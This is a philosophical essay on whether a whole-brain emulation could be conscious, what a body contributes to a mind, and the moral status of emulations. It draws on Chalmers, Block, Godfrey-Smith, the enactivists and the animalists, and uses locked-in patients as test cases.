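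Block's article "Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?" (2025) distinguishes a role, which is a pattern of causes and effects, from its realizer, the mechanism that fills the role. Fragility, for example, is the role of breaking when struck. A wine glass and a dry biscuit both fill it, though their internal structures differ. Block argues that consciousness may depend on the biological realizers of the brain's computations. If so, a machine could fill every computational role in Ruth's brain and feel nothing. A simple animal would also be a better candidate for consciousness than a sophisticated computer if biological realizers matter most, but a worse one if roles do.

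One realizer Block has suggested is the alternation between electrical and chemical signals in nervous systems. Godfrey-Smith replies that there may be an engineering reason for it, since a purely electrical network would be fast but hard to rewire through experience, and chemical synapses make learning easier. He doesn't see why the alternation should explain feeling. SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *Does consciousness require biology?* argues more generally that a realizer seems to fill roles of its own at a finer level. If the chemistry matters because of what it does, a functionalist can add that to the list of things a duplicate has to do. Block needs it to matter for some other reason, and it is hard to say what that would be.

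### A map of a neuron

The biologist Johannes Jaeger made a broader attack in a talk in Vienna in February 2026. In *The Cyborg Myth*, the written version, he argues that people who believe in uploading mistake a map for the territory. A scientist who describes a neuron as a device that receives and sends electrical spikes deliberately leaves out most of the neuron. Believers in uploading then assume that something built to fit this description is equivalent to a neuron.

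Jaeger contrasts replacing neurons with replacing the planks of a ship. A plank has a definite shape and place, and the shipwright can swap it in dry dock. A neuron behaves differently depending on its neighbours, its past and the chemicals around it, and it has to keep working during the swap because nobody can shut a brain down. Most of all, a cell makes itself. Its metabolism makes the chains that fold into proteins, and some of these proteins help maintain the conditions inside the cell that allow new proteins to fold. Because none of these processes could exist without the others, Jaeger thinks that nobody could list in advance everything a cell might do, even in principle, so no program can capture it all.

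This is a fair warning about Ruth's scan, since a model built from a fixed and sliced brain could omit a great deal, but it doesn't prove that the emulation feels nothing. The emulation has to reproduce only what matters to feeling, which may be much less than everything a neuron can do. For example, a neuron can fight off a virus, but Ruth could enjoy her wedding without her neurons doing so. Jaeger also accuses Chalmers of assuming that only spikes matter, but Chalmers says that if other brain cells contribute, artificial parts will replace them too. Jaeger accepts that there may be minds with "utterly alien chemistries", but he requires a system that manufactures itself. He puts the chance that uploading will ever work at basically zero, which is more confidence than these arguments support.

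In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel asks whether, on any such view, the missing biological ingredient would affect what a machine can do. If so, perhaps no ordinary computer could ever match the behaviour and general abilities of a frog, which he thinks is possible but speculative, given how much computers already do. Otherwise, a machine could learn, talk, cooperate and plan like a human being and still feel nothing, and consciousness would have surprisingly little to do with any of these activities. He adds that intelligent life has probably evolved elsewhere in the universe out of other materials, and that it would be odd if only our kind were conscious. That is a good reason not to insist on human biochemistry, but a weaker reason to think computers could be conscious, since the aliens would presumably be alive.

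### The fading argument

The best-known functionalist argument uses gradual replacement as evidence about consciousness rather than identity. Chalmers worked out the scenario in the most detail, though he did not invent it. Suppose that silicon cannot feel. Then there could be a machine, Robot, with the same functional organisation as Chalmers but no experiences.

Chalmers imagines a long row of beings between himself and Robot, who has chips in place of neurons. In the first, a chip replaces one of Chalmers's neurons, with tiny converters that let it receive and send the electrical and chemical signals the neuron would have. In the second, chips replace two neighbouring neurons, and so on until only chips are left. Each being is at a noisy basketball game with a headache, and they all behave alike because each chip does the job of the neuron it replaced. If Chalmers sees bright red and yellow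 uniforms and Robot sees nothing, experience must either stop suddenly or fade somewhere along the row.

If consciousness stopped suddenly while chips were replacing a brain's neurons one by one, replacing a single neuron would wipe out a whole field of vivid experience. An experimenter could then turn the experience on and off by swapping that neuron and its chip back and forth. Chalmers says that the laws of nature contain no such jumps anywhere else, and that any particular stopping point would be arbitrary. The experimenter could also replace the neuron piece by piece, in which case exchanging a few molecules would have to end the experience. He concludes that sudden loss is very unlikely, though he admits that nobody can disprove it.

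If experience faded, someone halfway along the row, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would see washed-out pink where Chalmers sees bright red. He would hear the crowd as a distant rumble and have only a twinge of headache. Yet he would praise the brilliant uniforms and complain about the noise, because he does everything Chalmers does. Joe would be conscious, attentive and rational, but wrong about almost everything he was experiencing, with no way to find out. Chalmers thinks this is also very unlikely, because in all familiar cases people who are conscious, attentive and rational can tell roughly what their experiences are like.

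So experience probably stays the same all along the row, which would mean that Robot is conscious, contrary to the initial supposition. Chalmers presents this as a plausibility argument, not a proof. In his later paper on uploading, he predicts that once people have relatives with partly artificial brains who behave normally, few will seriously doubt that those relatives are conscious. He may be right, but families would be just as convinced if their relatives' experience had faded.

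Stephen Law, a philosopher at Oxford, recently gave NDTV a shorter version of the argument. He said it doesn't matter what a new carburettor is made of, as long as it takes in petrol and air and delivers the mixture. The comparison helps show what the argument assumes, because mechanics know everything a carburettor is supposed to do, whereas neuroscientists don't yet know this about a neuron.

### Could a chip do everything a neuron does?

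Godfrey-Smith denies that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate in other materials makes sense. Functional similarity comes in degrees, and a chip that takes a millisecond longer than the neuron it replaces has not done exactly the same thing. As more neurons are replaced, he expects small differences in timing and behaviour to accumulate, and experience could change with them, first a little and then a lot.

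Replacing neurons with artificial parts raises more concrete problems than differences of milliseconds. Seth reports the philosopher Rosa Cao's example of nitric oxide, which neurons use as a signal. It passes freely through cell membranes, so artificial parts would have to detect it at an enormous number of places. He also cites research suggesting that neurons fire some spikes to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging chemicals. A chip has no such chemicals to clear, so copied spikes would have no protective function, but leaving them out would change the signals that neighbouring cells receive.

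Chalmers's reply, which Godfrey-Smith discusses, is that brains are noisy. A neuron in the same situation may fire slightly earlier or later, so a chip whose output falls within that range performs as well as the neuron reliably can. Godfrey-Smith answers that neurons also change through their own activity, so small differences compound. Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, likewise expects an emulation to diverge from its original over time.

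They are probably right about the drift, but drifting does not mean losing consciousness. Ruth herself would have turned out slightly differently if she had spent her last winter in another town. A mild fever or ten years of ageing also alters the timing of signals in the brain, and neither makes a person unconscious. A critic therefore has to identify a difference that matters, not just show that some difference will exist. Godfrey-Smith accepts this. He says his point about duplicates only frees people to ask whether biology matters, and he offers the brain's large-scale rhythms as a separate answer.

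The problem of duplication limits what the fading argument could establish about Ruth. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that Chalmers's principle is conditional: if a silicon system duplicates a conscious brain's organisation, it has the same experiences. The principle could be true even if no such system were possible, and it would then not show that an emulation only roughly resembling Ruth's brain is conscious. Chalmers likewise says that if neurons do something that no computation can reproduce, no program can be a functional duplicate of a brain.

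Experiments could help here. Seth describes new measures of whether a system's large-scale behaviour can be worked out without knowing its finer details. Engineers design computers so that it can, which is why a programmer can ignore individual transistors. If the same were true of brains at the level of neurons and synapses, a model at that level would leave out little that affects what the brain does. If not, even a very detailed scan of Ruth might have missed something important.

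### Would the patient notice?

Perfect chips would make the patient say throughout that everything looks and feels as it always did, whether or not his experience had changed. His saying so is therefore no evidence that his experience stayed the same. Anyone who distrusts Robot's reports has the same reason to distrust Joe's.

Block thinks the fading argument begs the question. If consciousness depends on living material, the patient's experience does change as that material is lost, but the patient may not notice. Seth likewise says that experience can change without the person noticing. In psychological experiments, for example, people regularly miss large changes to a scene in front of them.

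Chalmers could accept all this, since he doesn't rest his case on the reports alone. He argues that a rational and conscious being could hardly be so wrong about its own experience. Some real people are wrong on this scale, such as some patients with damage to the visual areas of the brain who are blind but insist that they can see. But their brains don't work normally, and Chalmers confines his claim to beings without any "functional pathology". Mogensen reports Block's reply that Joe does have a pathology, because the processes by which he judges his own experience are misfiring badly. Calling Joe healthy just because his parts work as Chalmers's do assumes that only function counts. Mogensen agrees that the argument has a gap here, although he wouldn't be surprised if someone found a way to close it.

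The same problem affects a companion argument, which Chalmers calls "dancing qualia" (qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks). In the thought experiment, surgeons install a silicon backup for part of a woman's brain, with a switch between the two. If the backup produced blue experiences where her neurons produced red ones, flipping the switch back and forth would make her tomato soup alternate between looking red and looking blue without her noticing. Chalmers finds that absurd, but Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, disagrees because the rest of her brain receives exactly the same signals whichever way the switch is set. According to Mogensen, Chalmers now considers the fading argument the stronger of the two.

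Still, if Joe's judgements about his experience can go so wrong while he functions perfectly, the critics must explain why anyone should trust a living person's judgements. They can't say that evolution made those judgements accurate, because natural selection works on what animals do. Joe does exactly what a fully conscious person does, so selection could not have favoured the conscious person over him. This doesn't refute the biological view, but it makes it harder to defend the claim that experience could fade without any effect on behaviour.

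### Neither sudden nor gradual

Mogensen tries to avoid that consequence by rejecting the choice between sudden loss and fading. The alternative is like what happens to a woollen jumper with a cable pattern when someone replaces the wool with nylon one thread at a time. The pattern never becomes fainter, but eventually it is no longer a pattern in wool. No particular thread marks the point where the jumper stops being woollen, because in the middle it is unclear whether the word still applies.

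Mogensen suggests that a conscious experience could be like the woollen pattern. Suppose that seeing the basketball game consists of one overall pattern of activity across the brain, and that only brain activity counts. The pattern stays the same as chips replace neurons, so Joe never has the different pattern that would give him pale pink. But it becomes unclear whether the assembly of cells and chips still counts as a brain. Halfway along the row, it is therefore indeterminate whether Joe has the original vivid experience, and he definitely has no other. By the end he has none. No single replacement turns the experience off, and Joe never mistakes a dim experience for a bright one.

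The proposal depends on two controversial assumptions: that experience consists of brain-wide patterns and that consciousness has vague boundaries. Many people will find the vagueness hard to accept, because whether a man has a headache seems to need a definite answer, at least from his own point of view, even if whether a jumper is woollen does not. But Godfrey-Smith independently thinks it likely that consciousness evolved without a sharp line between its absence and presence. If he is right about animals, there may also be no definite answer to whether a half-replaced brain is conscious.

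Mogensen also weakens one of Chalmers's objections to sudden loss. Some researchers think ordinary experience may consist of separate frames, with gaps that nobody notices because no one is conscious during them. If so, an experience that an experimenter can switch on and off is less bizarre than it sounds. This doesn't affect Chalmers's other objection, that any particular stopping point would be arbitrary.

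### Rainstorms and computers

Chalmers thinks that consciousness depends only on a system's organisation, in which case a good enough simulation of a conscious brain is conscious. One objection is that a simulated brain cannot feel anything, just as a simulated rainstorm does not get anybody wet. Chalmers answers that a simulation can have some properties of the original but not others. Being wet requires a liquid, which calculation cannot supply. Being a computer depends only on organisation, so a simulated computer is a computer. An emulated Commodore 64, for example, does arithmetic correctly.

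The contrast explains why the simulation need not be only a picture of a mind, but it doesn't establish which side consciousness is on. Chalmers relies on the replacement arguments for that, and anyone who found them unconvincing can still class consciousness with rain. Seth says that simulating something is guaranteed to produce it only if computation is enough to produce it, which is obviously not true of digestion. People sometimes reply that a simulated storm would feel wet to a simulated person in it. Seth rejects this reply because it presupposes that the simulated person can feel.

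In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026) argues that a computer can simulate consciousness but never produce it, partly because symbolic computation is not an intrinsic physical process. A voltage in a chip stands for a 1 only under some interpretation, but the voltages act on one another whether or not anyone interprets them, just as a program that controls a lift moves it even when the building is empty. A functionalist can say that the mind is made up of these causes and effects, not the symbols.

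Then it matters whether the machine has the right causes and effects inside it, and the patient at month 100 could differ from Ruth's emulation in this respect. The patient's chips might be wired together like neurons, with electrical rhythms sweeping across them. The emulation calculates how strong such a rhythm would be and stores the number in memory, but no such rhythm passes through its hardware. Godfrey-Smith holds that the relevant properties must be real features of the machine, not just modelled in it. He could therefore think that the patient feels and the emulation doesn't, although neither contains living tissue. Chalmers imagines a distant computer taking over the neurons' work by radio, and thinks that nothing important changes as long as the organisation stays the same.

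### Acting on a probability

Nobody can settle this dispute today, so the people responsible for an emulation would have to act on the probability that it is conscious. They could estimate this by multiplying the probability that the right organisation is enough for consciousness by the probability that this emulation copies that organisation closely enough. Estimates of 0.4 and 0.5 give 0.2, while estimates of 0.9 for both give about 0.8.

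Suppose an engineer has to repair a fault in Ruth's emulation while it is running. If the emulation can feel, the repair will cause an hour of severe pain, which counts as 100 units of harm. The engineer could damp its pain signals first, which would halve the pain and cost 5 units in time and money. Rebuilding the faulty part on separate hardware would prevent all the pain and cost 30 units. For each precaution, the table shows the pain prevented multiplied by the probability that the emulation can feel, minus the cost.

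| Precaution | Net benefit at 0.2 | Net benefit at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Damp the pain signals | 0.2 × 50 − 5 = 5 | 0.8 × 50 − 5 = 35 |
| Rebuild the part separately | 0.2 × 100 − 30 = −10 | 0.8 × 100 − 30 = 50 |

At 0.2 she should damp the signals, because the expected benefit of rebuilding is too small to justify it. At 0.5 the two precautions are equally good, and at 0.8 she should rebuild. Doing nothing would be wrong even at 0.2. Similar reasoning may already guide the AI company Anthropic. According to NDTV, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that nobody knows whether its models are conscious, but that the company has taken some precautions, such as letting them quit a task in certain situations.

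Multiplying gives a more disturbing answer when there are many emulations. Shulman and Bostrom, in a passage that Belrose quotes, imagine that the energy that sustains one human life for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. Suppose that in a power cut a hospital can either keep one patient on a ventilator or save ten emulations from permanent deletion. If each emulation has a 0.2 chance of being conscious, the expected number of conscious emulations is two. By this calculation, the hospital should save the emulations, assuming that each conscious being would lose equally much. But all ten run on the same kind of hardware, so probably either all of them can feel or none can. If the hospital saved them, there would be about an 80% chance that the patient had died for emulations that felt nothing. And because copying a file is easy, anyone with enough hardware could run enough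 emulations to outweigh any patient, however small the probability that each one is conscious.

Belrose treats consequences like this as a reason to doubt that machines can be conscious. But an unwelcome result isn't evidence about what can feel, so these consequences are a better reason to doubt the multiplication. A defender of the multiplication can reply that rescuers already face similar choices. If ten miners are behind a rockfall, with a 20% chance that all ten survived, and one man is calling from another tunnel, it isn't obviously wrong to dig for the ten, though plenty of rescuers would still dig for the man they can hear.

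## What a body contributes to a mind

The laboratory scanned only Ruth's brain. Even if a computer can feel, the company still has to decide what the emulation gets in place of the lungs, stomach and hands that her neurons exchanged signals with for seventy years. It could connect the model to a robot, give it a simulated body in a simulated room, or offer it only a text window. Some philosophers think a mind without a body would be badly damaged, and others think it could not exist.

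The idea that a body contributes to a mind can mean any of four claims, each stronger than the last. The *formation* claim is that a body shaped this mind in the past. The *support* claim is that a mind needs a body to keep sending it signals and regulating its condition. The *constitution* claim is that bodily processes are part of the mind, so a complete record of what happened in Ruth's brain would leave out some of her thinking or feeling. The *unity* claim is that a person is a living body with mental powers, in which case the laboratory had no separate mind to move. People often treat evidence for a weaker claim as if it established a stronger one.

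### Formation and support

Hardly anyone disputes the formation claim. *Embodiment or Envatment* (Cosmelli and Thompson, 2010) collects some of the evidence for it. Muscle twitches during sleep help wire spinal reflexes to fit the body's anatomy. In one experiment, infant ferrets heard through simulated adult ears, and how their brains coded the location of sounds seemed to depend entirely on the ears.

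Ruth's particular body must also have left marks on her brain, and a good scan copies them. The emulation therefore satisfies the formation claim before anyone gives it a robot or a simulated body. The claim requires the original body to have shaped the brain, but not to survive. Cosmelli and Thompson attribute to almost all philosophers the view that such a history is irrelevant to whether something is conscious now, and they do not dispute it.

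In the *Meditations* (1641), René Descartes wrote that he is not in his body as a sailor is in a ship, because he feels pain when his foot is damaged, whereas a sailor only sees damage to the hull. He said the same of hunger and thirst, but he still held that the mind is distinct from the body and could exist and reason without it. He also wrote that a disturbance anywhere along the nerve from the foot can make the mind feel pain in the foot. So the right signals from a robotic or simulated foot should cause Ruth as much pain as signals from her own.

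Modern writers think the signals matter for far more than pain. Fuchs (2020), in *The Circularity of the Embodied Mind*, describes two kinds of loop. One runs between the brain and the rest of the body and keeps the body's internal condition stable. The other runs from the brain through the muscles to the surroundings and back through the senses. Even talking seems to involve the second loop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* cites evidence that gestures help speakers process language as well as helping listeners follow it. Ruth, who used her hands to explain fractions throughout her career, might explain them less well if she had no hands.

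A robot with cameras and wheels would provide the outer loop but not the inner one. In *Leaky Levels and the Case for Proper Embodiment*, Mog Stapleton argues that an artificial system would have to be internally embodied to think as people do, because details of human physiology matter to thought and consciousness. A simulated body might meet this condition more easily than a robot, since it is probably easier to simulate a pancreas than to build one. Linssen and Koene expect emulations to have an avatar, either robotic or simulated. The emulation would move the avatar and receive the results as sensations.

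In *The Simulation That Failed*, Jon Cogburn and Emily Beck Cogburn point out that biologists mapped the nervous system of a nematode worm almost forty years ago and still cannot fully simulate the animal. They say this is partly because the worm's body affects what its neurons do, through hormones, the mechanics of movement and feedback from the muscles. They conclude that recreating human intelligence is almost certainly impossible. The evidence from the worm supports a more modest conclusion, that a model of a nervous system needs a model of a body. OpenWorm, the project they discuss, is trying to build both, and its slow progress doesn't prove that the task is impossible.

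### What a vat would have to do

In a familiar philosophical story, surgeons remove a brain, float it in a vat of nutrients and wire its nerve endings to a supercomputer, which stimulates them exactly as the body used to. The brain notices no difference. Philosophers mostly use the story to ask how anyone knows the world is real, but it also suggests that experience needs only a brain. Cosmelli and Thompson ask what the engineers would have to build for this to work.

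Anyone who wanted to sustain a mind in a vat would first have to keep the brain alive. A brain is about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of the energy the body gets from oxygen. Blood flow has to increase wherever neurons become more active, and the blood needs a pump and a supply of oxygen and glucose. A living brain helps to regulate this supply. When it needs more glucose, it makes the adrenal glands release cortisol and adrenaline, while the pancreas releases less insulin and the muscles take up less sugar. The brain's needs change with its activity, so no technician could set the supply in advance, and the vat would have to let the brain adjust it.

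These adjustments may matter to experience as well as to survival. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio has proposed that the brain continually maps the state of the body it regulates, and that the basic feeling of being someone arises from this map. If he is right, the vat must also have an internal state that the brain can monitor and keep within limits.

The engineers then have to supply the brain's sensory input. When Ruth moved her eyes, the signals in her optic nerves changed to match, and what she saw affected where she looked next. The computer would need a correct response ready for every movement the brain might make. The possible responses multiply too fast to store them all, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett has argued that even the fastest computer couldn't calculate them on demand. Cosmelli and Thompson think the engineers would have to give the brain real sense organs and limbs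 to control.

By this stage the vat regulates itself, responds to the brain and acts in the world under the brain's direction, so it is hard to see why it should still be called a vat. Cosmelli and Thompson's default hypothesis is that any vat able to do all this would be a substitute body. Brain and vat together would have to regulate the matter and energy that flow through them, as well as their own sensing and acting in the outside world. A later version of the argument, Thompson and Cosmelli's *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World* (2011), specifies that the substitute must share a human body's functional organisation but need not be made of the same materials.

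This is a good argument about living brains, but it applies only partly to an emulation. Simulated neurons use no oxygen, so a programmer can treat them as always having enough. Linssen and Koene suggest that the local control of blood flow might have effects too small to notice without special tests, and that copying the brain's limited supply of oxygen may even be undesirable. Hormones are harder to leave out, because they change how neurons behave. If the emulation hears that Ruth's son has had an accident, the program has to calculate how much cortisol her adrenal glands would have released. A program that does this for every organ that affects the brain in effect gives the emulation a simulated body.

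It is less clear whether such a body meets Cosmelli and Thompson's own requirements. A robot can sense and act in the outside world, but it does little to regulate its own energy beyond returning to a charger. A simulated body regulates only simulated energy and may never interact with anything outside a simulated room. Both fail on a strict reading of the requirements. If functional organisation is enough, a robot that maintained itself should pass, and perhaps a simulated body whose owner can talk to people outside should too. Neither reading requires Ruth's original body, since a premise of the argument is that an engineered substitute would do.

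### Is the body part of the mind?

Thompson and Cosmelli go beyond the support claim to defend enactivism, the view that experience is something a whole organism does as it regulates itself and interacts with its surroundings. Alva Noë takes a similar view in *Life Is the Way the Animal Is in the World*, locating an animal's life in its interactions with its world and not inside the animal.

The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty is an important source for this view. His *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945) describes the lived body, which is the body as a person perceives and acts with it, as opposed to the physical body that a doctor examines. Ruth, for example, could reach for her glasses without first having to find her arm. *Enactivism and Ecological Psychology* explains that people always experience the lived body as their own, and that it is a centre of agency as well as of experience.

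Merleau-Ponty's example of a blind man's stick suggests that a lived body can include things other than flesh. A practised user no longer experiences the stick as an object in his hand, but feels the kerb at the end of it. An emulation could probably learn to use a robot arm, or a simulated one, in the same way. Nothing in the example suggests that Ruth's lived body has to be the one she was born with.

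Under the higher standard in *Functional body and sentient body*, a mind depends on a body that itself feels, as well as moving and acting. A robot's body moves and acts, but whether it feels is much the same question as whether the emulation controlling it feels, so this standard doesn't give the company a test it could apply.

Ned Block objects that enactivists confuse what causes an experience with what makes it up. Ruth may have needed eyes to see a red coat, but he thinks her experience would have felt the same if the same pattern of activity had arisen in her brain without them. He even imagines particles coming together by chance to form a bodiless brain in the right state. Thompson and Cosmelli see no reason to think that this brain would experience anything. They compare it to a stomach that goes through all its usual states outside a body and still digests nothing. The comparison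 doesn't help them much, because everyone agrees that digestion needs food, while the dispute is about whether experience needs a body and a world. They have a stronger argument when they ask what this brain is made of. If it is only neurons, it lacks the glial cells, which seem to be critical to learning, and the immune cells that help regulate mood and pain, and nobody knows which of these an experience requires.

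The philosopher Jesse Prinz relies on evidence instead of thought experiments. Researchers have found no cells outside the brain that change in step with experience, and people can feel pain in a limb they have lost. Thompson and Cosmelli answer that such research is done on people who are already conscious, so it can't explain why someone is conscious at all. Being conscious at all depends on structures deep in the brain that help regulate the body and are densely connected to it. But those structures are still part of the brain, and Thompson and Cosmelli concede that experience could depend on brain states alone even if nobody could ever separate a working brain from a body.

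Their argument is therefore much better evidence for the support claim than for the constitution claim. It adds a point about research, that scientists who study neurons in isolation will probably not be able to explain consciousness. Robert Rupert, in *Embodiment, Consciousness, and Neurophenomenology*, doubts that studying the body as well helps, because he thinks attention to bodily processes has made no progress on explaining why there is any experience at all.

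### A living body with mental powers

The unity claim goes back to Aristotle, who thought that a living thing is a unity of matter and form. He took the soul to be the form of the body, roughly the organised set of powers that make it alive, such as feeding itself, perceiving and thinking. He says that asking whether soul and body are one is as pointless as asking whether wax and the shape stamped on it are one. If an eye were an animal, sight would be its soul, and an eye that could no longer see would be an eye in name only. On this view, Ruth's mind can no more be moved to a computer than sight can be taken out of an eye.

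*The Brain A Mediating Organ* presents a similar modern view, in which the mind is an activity of the whole living being and the brain is one of its organs. Hauskeller (2012), in *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, uses similar ideas to argue against uploading. He argues that he still exists when he is completely unconscious, because he still breathes and his blood still flows, so he cannot be his mind. He also argues that he isn't his brain, since people, not brains, laugh and love.

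The argument from unconsciousness is weak, because it is at least as natural to call an unconscious person's mind idle as to call it absent. Hauskeller is more persuasive about what people care for. The only selves anyone has met have had bodies, and people love each other partly for the way they hold a knife or sip their tea. He expects an upload to be at best a "stripped-down, rudimentary self", and expects that a program would be hard to love even if it were conscious. Ruth's son, who also loved her when they spoke by telephone, might find it easier than Hauskeller expects. In any case, a being that is hard to love can still suffer, and Hauskeller himself says that only experience could show whether an emulation would be conscious.

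Whether a robot could satisfy the unity claim depends on which part of Aristotle's view one emphasises. If the powers of perception and thought are what matter, a machine that had them might be a new unity of matter and form. But Aristotle also held that living things, unlike a bed or a cloak, have their own source of growth and change. On that view, a robot would have to be alive in some sense, and a simulated body would not qualify. The woman with the regrown brain (case E) qualifies easily, although her body is new. The unity claim therefore requires a living body, but not Ruth's. The woman might still not be Ruth, as animalists would say.

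| Claim | Would a robot body satisfy it? | Would a simulated body satisfy it? | Does it demand the original body? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formation | The scan already does | The scan already does | Yes, but only in the past |
| Support | Yes, if it also supplies internal signals | Yes, on the same condition | No |
| Constitution | Perhaps, if it also maintains itself | Disputed | No |
| Unity | Only if it is alive | No | Not for being a person, though perhaps for being Ruth |

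Someone who accepts the unity claim may refuse to call the emulation a person. The emulation could still be a moral patient, since a dog is a moral patient without being a person.

Massimiliano Cappuccio (2017), in *Mind-upload*, thinks that most critics of uploading have looked for the problem in the wrong place. He is less worried about whether an artificial system could be conscious than about the assumption that we could still identify and count minds after reducing them to abstract patterns. If the company ran Ruth's program on two machines, no one could tell from the pattern alone whether there were now two minds or one. If the machines were robot bodies with separate experiences, there would at least be a reason to count two.

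### Testing the claims on patients

If moral status depended on how well a person's body worked, some people would lose it through illness or injury. Locked-in syndrome, one of the most severe cases, usually follows a brainstem stroke. Maciejewicz (2022), in *Neuroscience of consciousness in the locked‐in syndrome*, describes it as total paralysis with consciousness and cognitive capacity intact, though many patients can still blink or move their eyes, and some have dictated letters or books that way. Few people would say such a patient matters less than she did before her stroke.

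In *Locked-in syndrome*, Kyselo and Di Paolo (2015) use the condition to test theories of embodiment. If thinking consisted of using bodily skills, it would be hard to explain how someone who cannot move can think. A theorist might reply that the patient acquired her mind by moving about earlier in life, but this gives the body only a historical role, which is just the formation claim. Kyselo and Di Paolo prefer enactivism because it connects embodiment with forms of agency that survive paralysis. This lets the theory account for locked-in patients, but it also makes it easier for an emulation to count as embodied. Ruth's emulation has no limbs, but it answers questions and asks the company to leave it running.

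A locked-in patient still has a body. Her heart beats, her hormones circulate, and she may feel a hand on her arm. Her case is a problem for theories that require movement but not for the support claim.

A complete spinal cord injury high in the neck takes away feeling and movement in most of the body, and the patient may need a ventilator. The vagus nerve bypasses the spinal cord, so it still carries signals between the brain and the heart and gut. *What the study of spinal cord injured patients can tell us about the significance of the body in cognition* compares such injuries with other conditions that weaken the link between brain and body. Locked-in syndrome may disconnect the two even more thoroughly, and researchers have found changes in how locked-in patients represent their bodies. But these patients also have brain damage, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the disconnection.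 They are rare, and communicating with them is difficult, which limits how thoroughly researchers can test them.

A patient with an artificial heart goes on thinking and feeling, although Aristotle took the heart to be the centre of sensation. The support a mind needs therefore does not have to come from organic parts alone. The patient also keeps the same moral status, as he would with an artificial hip.

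These patients don't show that a mind needs no body at all, because each of them kept some bodily functions. The man with the artificial heart can walk across the room, and the locked-in woman has her own pulse. An emulation that communicates only through text might lack everything that any of them has lost, and no patient has ever lost all of it at once. If nothing can be conscious in that condition, the emulation would have no interests to protect until somebody gave it a body, though a robotic or simulated body might be enough.

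### What a badly embodied emulation might suffer

A being can have full moral status and still have a miserable life. Nobody has observed an emulation in distress, so claims about its welfare have to rely on what we know about human brains and patients.

Damasio suspects that a brain with artificial inputs might have some mind, but not a normal one. The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro objects that if the inputs matched the normal ones exactly, the mind would be normal too, and if they didn't, the thought experiment has not been carried out as described. An imperfect match matters more for an emulation's welfare. Thompson and Cosmelli think a perfect match is probably impossible, because most inputs result from the brain's own unpredictable activity. They leave open whether an imperfect match would produce some kind of consciousness. If it would, the first emulations might be able to suffer from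 errors in their bodies.

An emulation without a body might feel phantom pain in all four limbs. Breathing could be worse. Ruth's brainstem made her desperate for air when her blood contained too much carbon dioxide. If the programmers left out the lungs and gave the emulated brainstem the wrong carbon dioxide reading, the emulation might feel that it was suffocating, and no breath could relieve it. It could stay in that state for as long as the computer ran, whereas a suffocating human dies within minutes.

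A body can also run at the wrong speed for its mind. If Ruth's emulation ran 65 times slower than real time, like the 86-billion-neuron simulation, and watched the world through a robot's cameras, an hour's visit from her son would seem to last less than a minute. A simulated room could run at the emulation's speed, but her son would still have to wait more than an hour for a reply that took her a minute.

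Poor senses would probably change the emulation even if they caused it no pain. The neuroscientist Nicolas Rougier argues in The Conversation that the first robot bodies would see and move much less well than human ones, and that this would affect the uploaded mind because thinking depends on how we perceive and act. The change need not be a disaster, since people who go blind also have to learn to deal with the world differently. But they usually have help, and the emulation would need it too.

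The emulation could also be conscious without being able to tell anyone. Doctors have sometimes taken locked-in patients to be unconscious, and engineers could easily make the same mistake with a model whose speech doesn't work yet. They might run it for days to test its memory circuits while it tried to ask them to stop. A text window would prevent the worst of this, but it might not be enough for a decent life. Ruth's son might get prompt answers from her but never hear her laugh. Van Balen, van Grunsven and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers who design brain-computer interfaces for paralysed people focus on speed and accuracy and overlook how much else communication means to a person.

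Paralysis can be less terrible than healthy people imagine. In a survey that Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues published in 2011, most of the long-term locked-in patients who rated their wellbeing said they were happy, though a substantial minority were not. The unhappiest patients may have been less likely to reply, and those who did reply had living bodies and people to care for them. Marta Prieto and Vidal (2018), in *Phenomenology of the Locked-In Syndrome*, point out that there is still no systematic knowledge of how patients experience the condition. So it would be wrong to assume either that an emulation with a limited body must be wretched or that it will adapt.

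Some of the harm might be treatable. Pistoia, Carolei and colleagues (2017), in *Embodied Medicine*, suggest that locked-in patients could benefit from technology that alters their inner sense of the body, such as virtual reality. This is a proposal, not a trial result. Engineers could adjust an emulation's inner signals far more directly than a doctor can adjust a patient's, so they could correct the carbon dioxide value as soon as they knew about it. They would first need to give the emulation a way to report distress, and preferably to pause itself.

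Linssen and Koene expect the makers of emulations to weigh accuracy against cost, and they worry that only the wealthy will be able to afford the better versions. The same could happen with simulated bodies. Customers wouldn't notice a missing stomach, so a company that sold conversations with the dead would have little commercial reason to simulate one, even though the emulation might notice its absence all the time.

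Whether a body is bad for a mind depends partly on where the mind came from. A mind that engineers designed from scratch might never miss having legs, but Ruth's emulation probably would, because her brain developed in a body that had them. The formation claim has no bearing on whether the emulation is a moral patient, but it is a good guide to what the emulation would need. In *Appendix K*, the historian Michael Bess asks why anyone should bother building a machine body if the result is just another humanlike person. One possible reason is that an emulation that remembered being a humanlike person might want such a body.

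## Whether a person is a living organism

Even if the emulation is conscious and the company gives it a comfortable simulated body, Ruth's son may want to know whether it is his mother. Animalists would say it isn't, because on their view his mother was a living organism, and that organism is dead.

Animalism is the claim that each of us is numerically identical to a human animal. On this view, Ruth was the animal that slept in her bed and caught her colds, not something that lived in that animal or controlled it. Plato, Descartes, Locke and Kant all denied animalism, though it may sound obvious. In *An Argument for Animalism*, Eric Olson (2003) guessed that nine out of ten philosophers then writing about personal identity either rejected it or said things incompatible with it.

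Animalism is a claim about human people, and it leaves room for people of other kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animalism* (2014) mentions robots, angels and aliens as beings that might be people without being animals. Animalism also doesn't require every human animal to be a person, since an embryo is a human animal and has no thoughts. So an animalist can call Ruth's emulation a person and treat it as one, but he denies that it is the same individual who used to teach fractions.

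### The thinking-animal argument

Imagine Ruth before her illness, sitting in her armchair and marking homework. Applied to her, Olson's argument goes like this:

1. A human animal is sitting in the armchair.
2. The human animal in the armchair is thinking.
3. Ruth is the one and only thinking being in the armchair.
4. So Ruth is that animal.

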